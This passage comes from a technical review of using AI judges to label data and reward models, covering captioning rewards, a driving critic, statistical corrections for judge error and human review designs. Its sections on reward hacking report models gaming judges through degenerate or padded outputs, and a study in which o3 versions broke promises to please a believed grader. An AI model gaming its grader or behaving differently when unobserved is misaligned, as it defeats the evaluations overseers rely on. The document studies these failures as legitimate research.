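A caption's low REF score does not show which mistake caused it. For DiaCap, Ji and colleagues split the reward into parts. The timing reward gives full credit for a start or end time within 0.3 seconds of the reference. Credit then falls linearly to zero at one second.

Two more rewards cover speakers. The grouping reward ignores the descriptions and checks whether each person's lines share one speaker label. It pairs each real speaker with a different predicted speaker so that as many lines as possible match, and the score is the share of all lines that match. For the binding reward, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges from the clip whether each description fits the person who spoke. The score is the share of each person's lines with a fitting description, averaged over people.

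Suppose the woman in the hallway speaks four lines and the man speaks one. If no lines are joined, three kinds of mistake receive the following scores.

| Mistake | REF | Grouping | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's line goes to the woman | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The two descriptions are swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The woman appears as two people, each with two of her lines | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The man's only line counts for a fifth of REF but half of the binding reward, so getting minor speakers right raises the student's binding reward more than its REF score. Only the grouping reward penalises the last mistake. DiaCap's total reward weights grouping and binding at 0.4 each and timing at 0.2.

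The team applied these rewards to the roughly 2,900 clips that people had corrected. The set included some single-speaker clips as well as the difficult scenes, so that the student would not learn to add people. The versions below show what each choice contributed to the speaker score.

| Training of DiaCap | REF, subtitles blurred | REF, subtitles visible |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.58 | 69.44 |
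| Split reward, random clips, automatic labels | 69.89 | 70.88 |
| Split reward, difficult clips, automatic labels | 70.32 | 71.34 |
| Split reward, difficult clips, human-corrected labels | 71.70 | 71.87 |
| REF and timing reward, difficult clips, human-corrected labels | 70.40 | 70.71 |

These results help answer the question that DiaDem's ablations left open. Reinforcement learning against automatic labels produced more than half of the total gain. Human correction added 1.38 points with blurred subtitles and 0.53 with visible ones. Human correction is therefore useful, but a student can improve without it.

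The split reward also produced a higher REF than training on REF directly. Ji and colleagues credit this mainly to the extra weight for people who speak little. They report one result per version, so some of the lead could be due to chance. As with DiaDem, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges speakers both in training and in the test. This overlap could inflate the gain over supervised fine-tuning, but it is less likely to explain why the split reward did better than REF.

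### From Gemini's labels to a driving critic

A longer chain of models gives errors more chances to build up. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a self-driving planner that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names an action and draws a path. They wanted each step to follow from the earlier ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 examples for consistency. The team then trained a small Qwen model on these labels as a critic and used its scores as part of the planner's reward.

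Four people checked 100 of the examples. The table covers each step from Gemini's labels to the trained planner. The critic's accuracy is the average of its rates of agreement with Gemini on consistent and inconsistent examples. The last two columns compare the planner with one rewarded by another model judge, which compared that planner's reasoning with an expert example.

| Link | Gemini and human majority | Gemini and individuals, kappa | Critic's accuracy | Planner trained with critic, consistent | Planner trained with other judge, consistent |
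|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to description | 87% | 0.500 | 81% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| Description to justification | 87% | 0.385 | 78% | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| Justification to action | 95% | 0.720 | 94% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Action to path | 88% | 0.625 | 88% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Justification to path | 88% | 0.628 | 90% | 71.1% | 64.8% |

The percentages for agreement with the majority leave out five to ten examples per link, probably because the four people were evenly split on them. Kappa between Gemini and the majority ranged from 0.523 to 0.832. The lower figures in the table compare Gemini with one person at a time. On every link except the second, people agreed with one another about as well as Gemini agreed with them.

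On that link, Gemini matched the human majority 87% of the time and the critic matched Gemini 78% of the time. If their errors were independent, the critic would match people only about 71% of the time. The planner trained with this critic was consistent on all five links in 61.4% of German test scenes, against 57.5% for the other judge and 43.4% for a reward based on the path alone. But on the first two links, where the critic was least accurate, this planner did worse than the one trained with the other judge. Foutter and colleagues think the critic's weaknesses carried over into the planner. The figures fit that explanation, but comparison with an expert example may also be especially helpful for describing a scene.

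Gemini also graded these final results, and the people had checked only examples from before reinforcement learning. The planner learned to earn higher grades from Gemini, but there is no direct evidence that people would agree with those grades. Another test placed hazards such as fires and falling cyclists in 66 scenes. The paper reports that the planner responded consistently 1.6 times as often as a leading rival, but the rates were 7.6% and 4.6%, or about five scenes and three scenes respectively.

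### When training finds the judge's mistakes

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. It can happen whenever the judge overrates some captions, even if the student model does no planning.

Suppose a judge's score is a caption's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The judge's scores would then correlate with true quality at 0.71, which would look good in a validation study. If the student writes eight captions for a clip, the one with the top score will appear, on average, to be about 2.0 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.0 above, because half of its apparent advantage is the judge's error.

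If that error is random, the winning captions for different clips have nothing else in common, and the student learns little from it. A consistent error, such as a bonus for length, gives the winners a shared trait, which the student learns. A speech model could likewise exploit the acoustic shortcuts that *SpeechCritic* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses of speech judges.

Training can also lead the student to produce outputs unlike any that developers used to validate the judge. Suppose they validate a judge on captions of 50 to 150 words, where the longer ones are better because they leave out less. A judge that only rewards length will agree well with people. After training, the student may write 600 words, most of them padding. The judge will still give these captions high marks, and the validation study couldn't have revealed the problem because it contained no captions like them.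 DiaDem's training included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model and a reward that controls length. Such limits slow the drift but don't make the judge more accurate.

In *CapRL++* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter captioning model with GRPO, using a multimodal judge of similar size called UnifiedReward to score its captions. The captions grew shorter until the model wrote only ":description", and its captioning ability got worse. Another judge had the opposite weakness and rewarded long passages with little basis in the image. Models trained with either judge were much worse captioners than one trained with a reward based on how many questions about the image a text-only model could answer from the caption.

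Other failures are harder to notice than such a complete collapse because training appears to be succeeding. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a study of written conversation, the judge's rewards rose throughout training while the model learned to write long, over-accommodating replies unlike those of the real speakers.

Larger students do not necessarily avoid the problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones, using a simple reward rule that favoured refusals. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter student's outputs as reward hacking and 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter student's. Even the larger student gave a worse answer than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

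Yao and colleagues also measured hacking in only the outputs that earned more reward than the starting model's. For several rewards, the rate was higher in this group than overall, so training was creating new failures as well as preserving old ones. Checking answers against a reference cut the rate for the smallest student to 25.5%, but adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised it to 27.7%. On questions about charts, a model judge that checked the evidence reduced hacking. A judge can therefore be a safer reward than a crude rule, although the two evidence checks were tried on different tasks.

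Splitting a reward into parts, as DiaCap does, can make these failures easier to find. But it does not eliminate them, according to *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which used a strong multimodal judge to list separate errors in captions.

### When the model aims at the grader

A student model can exploit a judge without having any beliefs about it. More capable models may also form beliefs about what their grader rewards and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy its grader behaves like one trying to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior.

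To tell them apart, the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

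| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance cannot explain a change this large. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely during training to side with the grader on matters of style, though not equally in every test. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the trend seems specific to graders.

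The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tasks involved text and code, not sound or video. A small captioning model like DiaCap, trained with only 100 steps of reinforcement learning, is unlikely to have comparable beliefs about its judge. The risk is greater when developers use a judge to train a large general-purpose model. If such a model learns to optimize for the judge's verdict, it may do well on every test that the same judge grades but behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

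## How can the errors be measured and reduced?

When a developer uses a judge to count bad labels, the judge's own mistakes affect the count. The developer can correct the count with some human labels and a little arithmetic, but repairing the labels themselves takes other methods.

### Correcting the count

Suppose Gemini flags 12% of 100,000 one-minute clips as gibberish. Its sensitivity, the share of gibberish clips it flags, is 0.83. Its specificity, the share of normal clips it leaves unflagged, is 0.95. The flagged clips are then 83% of the gibberish plus 5% of the normal speech:

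p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here p is the share flagged, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity and θ is the true share of gibberish. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = 0.07 / 0.78 = 0.09

So about 9% of the clips are gibberish. The formula dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, where tests also miss cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

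When true cases are rare, the estimated rate depends heavily on specificity. The same flags imply 14.5% gibberish if specificity is 1.00 and 2.7% if it is 0.90. The earlier listening study of gibberish can't provide reliable figures for the formula because it had only 16 normal clips and chose its sample based on Gemini's own flags.

The standard error of the corrected share is

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

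where n is the number of clips the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of normal and gibberish clips with human labels. Running the judge on more clips shrinks only the first term. If people label 200 random clips, of which about 18 turn out to be gibberish, the 95% margin is about 4.2 percentage points however many clips Gemini scores. The same 200 labels without Gemini would give a margin of 4.0 points. The correction removes the bias, but in this case the judge adds nothing.

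The corrected estimate from a model judge is often no more precise than an estimate from human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough to improve precision. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives a more precise estimate from the same human labels. It takes the judge's average score over the whole collection and adds the average human-minus-judge gap from a small, random, human-labeled sample.

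Suppose people label 200 random clips and find 20 with gibberish, while Gemini flags 26, with nine false alarms and three misses. The average gap is −6/200, or −3 points, so the estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%. Its standard error is

√( variance of the judge's scores / n + variance of the gaps / m )

where m is the number of human-labelled items. Here the margin is about 3.4 points. A calibration offset does no harm, because a judge that always scores one point too high has the same gap every time, and only variation in the gap adds uncertainty.

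If the gaps vary more than the human scores do, plain PPI is worse than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by weighting the judge's scores according to how well they predict human labels. These are the margins for the gibberish example, with 200 random human labels.

| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.2 |
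| PPI | 3.4 |
| PPI++ | 2.9 |

Theory explains the order of the last three rows. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the older correction, provided people label a random subset.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a judge is worth:

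effective human labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation of 0.640 on reading style gives a ρ² of 0.41, which meets the recommendation, and 100 human labels combined with its scores would be equivalent to about 170 human labels alone. In the Salesforce study of voice agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash's best correlation was 0.25, a ρ² of 0.06, and 100 human labels would be equivalent to about 107.

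### When the corrections fail

PPI fails if the human sample isn't random. Suppose the developer collects a balanced set, half gibberish and half normal, because real gibberish is hard to find. Gemini misses 17% of the gibberish half and wrongly flags 5% of the normal half, so people find 6 points more gibberish in the set than Gemini does. Adding this gap to the 12% gives 18%, twice the true figure. The older correction still gives 9%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how much gibberish the sample contains. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason.

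However, the older correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the collection. If the balanced set contains only blatant gibberish, Gemini's measured sensitivity will be too high.

Comparing two systems is even riskier, because a judge may mark one more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

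| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong result much worse. The formula divides by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, where the judge was barely better than guessing. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead, but its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler advises measuring this quantity separately for each system before comparing them, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between them. The shared correction can still fail when this check finds no difference. In mathematics, the two models were almost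 level and the judge's quality did not differ detectably between them, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings on a fixed scale, tests on raw judge scores found false differences between systems most often when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. If developers tune the judge's prompt on the same human labels they later use to measure its errors, they will underestimate its errors on new material, and the correction will be unreliable. Arawjo recommends using a separate set of labels for tuning.

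All these methods correct an average, so a developer can use them to estimate, for example, that 9% of clips are gibberish, but not to find which ones. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) adjusts individual scores, and with between 20 and 320 human-labelled items, its adjusted scores were better than the raw ones. But a student model trains on the labels themselves, such as transcripts, and adjusting a score can't restore dialogue that a transcript left out.

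### Building an anchor set

A random sample of human labels is enough to estimate the overall error rate, but it may contain very few of the clips the model is most likely to mislabel. A developer can avoid this by stratifying the anchor set, which means dividing the collection into groups and sampling at random within each.

The table shows an invented example in which people check the speaker of one line from each of 400 clips. A clip that fits several groups goes in the lowest of them.

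| Group | Share of collection | Clips checked | Wrong speaker | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 160 | 8 (5%) | 4.0 points |
| Strong accents | 8% | 80 | 12 (15%) | 1.2 points |
| Off-screen speaker | 8% | 80 | 32 (40%) | 3.2 points |
| Overlapping speech | 4% | 80 | 24 (30%) | 1.2 points |

Of the 400 lines, 76 (19%) have the wrong speaker. This is higher than the error rate for the whole collection, because the set deliberately includes a larger share of hard clips. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the collection gives 9.6%, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

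Sampling in proportion to the groups' sizes would reduce the overall margin slightly, to 2.7 points, but only 16 clips would have overlapping speech. The margin for that group's error rate would then be about 22 points, compared with 10 when people check 80 clips. Oversampling hard cases therefore shows developers more precisely where the labels fail, with little loss of precision in the overall error rate. Arawjo's minimum of 30 labels per condition (and never fewer than 15) would leave a margin of about 16 points for a group with a 30% error rate.

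The developer has to sort the clips before anyone labels them. Small models that count voices and faces, like those in the DiaCap pipeline, could do much of the sorting. Their mistakes don't bias the result, because a clip whose off-screen speaker they miss goes into the ordinary group and can still be sampled from there.

Developers can also group items by the judge's score before sampling them for human rating. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that this captures most of the benefit of using the judge's scores. They divided items into ten score bands, sampled from each band in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human ratings. Adding the best fixed PPI-type correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00–5.27% in their main tests. Grouping by score is a good starting point for developers who want to avoid more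 complicated estimators.

Liu and colleagues also found that collecting fewer human labels where the judge seems confident can increase the error if people's verdicts on those items vary. Gemini's emotion labels carry this risk because its stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. If the judge's accuracy varies between groups of items, a developer can apply PPI within each group and combine the weighted results. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can narrow the confidence interval considerably.

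An anchor set of 400 clips would take 140 hours and cost $1,400 at the rates used earlier for human captioning (21 minutes per short video, at $10 an hour). Using three annotators per clip would triple both figures. At least some annotators should work without a model's draft, so that they don't overlook the same lines the model did.

### Sending disputed items to people

One way to find wrong labels without paying people to check everything is to have two unrelated models label each item, then have people check the items on which the models disagree.

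In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to build a test of whether models can find mistakes in reasoning about sound. Six open models answered questions about recordings and explained their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus then independently marked each step as correct or as one of six kinds of error, such as a misheard word or a sound that isn't in the recording. The finished benchmark has 3,872 chains of reasoning and 23,497 steps.

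The amount of human review depended on how far the two models agreed:

- If they agreed on every step and every kind of error, the chain passed. Two people checked a random 200 of these chains.
- If they disagreed slightly, two people labelled the chain independently and a third settled any differences. The team discarded the chain if all three disagreed.
- If they disagreed substantially, the team first removed chains that were badly written or badly divided into steps, then reviewed the rest in the same way.

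In the sample of 200, the two reviewers agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time and on the kind of error more than 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agreement between the models is a reliable signal. But these figures measure agreement between the reviewers, which shows that the task is clear enough for people to agree on. They don't show how often the reviewers found a mistake that both models had made.

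Such mistakes go undetected unless they fall in the sample. The prompt makes some of them more likely, because it tells both models to prefer "correct" if they are still unsure about a sound after listening again. The models will therefore agree on a faint sound that neither can identify. Using models from different companies reduces the risk of shared mistakes, as the team intended, but unrelated models can still find the same recordings difficult.

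Shared mistakes also make the agreement figure look better. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong.

| | Models agree | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half of each model's mistakes shared | 90% | 5.6% |

The pair with the higher agreement has the worse agreed labels, so a developer needs to check a random sample of agreed items regardless of the agreement rate. Finding no mistakes in 200 of them would put the true error rate for agreed items below about 1.5%. Any overall estimate should include these checks and weight agreed and disputed items by their shares of the full dataset, because a set made up mostly of disputed items is not a random sample.

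Having people review the clips on which two models disagree is still far more efficient than having them check clips at random. If each model mislabels 7,000 of 70,000 clips and half of those errors are shared, the models would disagree on 7,000 clips. Reviewing these would correct 3,500 of the first model's errors, while reviewing 7,000 clips at random would correct about 700. The 3,500 errors that both models made would remain.

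*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a small model to predict, for each item, whether a judge's score will be close to the human one. These predictions could also be used to choose which items people review. This could catch mistakes that the judges share if those mistakes follow a pattern, but the model needs human scores to learn from, including scores for items on which the judges agreed.

### Crowd workers, experts and Gemini

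VGGSounder combines people and models in a different order, with models suggesting labels and people making the decision. Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) built it to repair the VGGSound test set, which has 15,446 ten-second videos, each with one of 309 labels such as "dog barking". The test set needed repair because many clips contain several sounds, and some labels describe things that nobody can see or hear.

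Four experts first labelled 417 clips as a trusted set. In about a quarter of these, the original label was absent. The team then collected suggestions from several models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and added common sounds such as speech and wind to every list. The lists averaged 30 suggestions per clip and contained 93% of the experts' labels.

Crowd workers, paid the US minimum wage, marked each suggestion as audible, visible, both or neither, and could add missing labels. Each batch of 20 clips contained two from the trusted set, and the team rejected batches in which workers labelled those two poorly. The team combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the true labels and each worker's reliability together. It starts from a rough guess at the labels, scores the workers against it, gives better workers more weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

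Even reliable workers can make the same mistake, so volunteers with computer science training corrected 3,616 clips flagged by software. The merging method also deleted too many labels for common sounds, such as wind and speech. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked these labels where Dawid–Skene and a simple majority vote differed. The team reviewed its proposals and accepted them all, which could mean that Gemini was right every time or that the reviewers were too ready to agree with it.

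The final labels have a macro-averaged F1 of 0.68 against the experts' trusted set. This average gives every class equal weight, and with 417 clips for 309 classes, the scores for many classes depend on a few examples. Even so, the result suggests that several layers of checking don't guarantee agreement with experts. It may also overstate that agreement, because the same trusted clips were used in ranking the workers and setting up the merging.

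### Matching the remedy to the error

No single check covers every kind of error. The costs below are for the 70,000 clips in the earlier pricing example, at about 4.4 cents per clip for the model and $3.50 per clip for a person.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Approximate extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request twice more | Random mistakes | Anything the model gets wrong every time | $6,200 |
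| A second model family | One family's blind spots and self-preference | Mistakes both families make | $3,100 at similar prices |
| Specialist tools | Errors in one measurable property, such as timing | Errors of meaning | Depends on the tool |
| Human review of the disputed 10% | Mistakes on which the models differ | Mistakes on which they agree | $24,500 |
| A fixed model version | Unplanned changes in labels or scores | Every mistake that version makes | Hosting, for an open model |

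The human cost estimate is probably too high for simple corrections, since the 21 minutes per video included choosing the videos and writing questions. Even at a third of that cost, people would be more expensive than running the second model, so it makes sense to use them only where cheaper checks are inconclusive.

A second model family is most useful as a checker. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, most of the stronger open models were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning, though the comparison doesn't rule out that their own reasoning was also harder to check. Averaging scores across families, as Pomms does, mainly reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism.

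Specialist tools give the clearest gains on narrow errors. Examples are the speech aligner that corrected Gemini's timestamps and the proposed signal-processing check for clipping, though neither could be used to judge whether an apology sounds sincere.

Staying on one model version is straightforward only with open models. Gemini users can save every label with the exact model name, prompt and settings, and run the 200-call upgrade audit on a replacement before switching. At the clip prices above, those calls would cost about $9. The human labels for the anchor set are the main expense, but the developer can reuse them for each new version.
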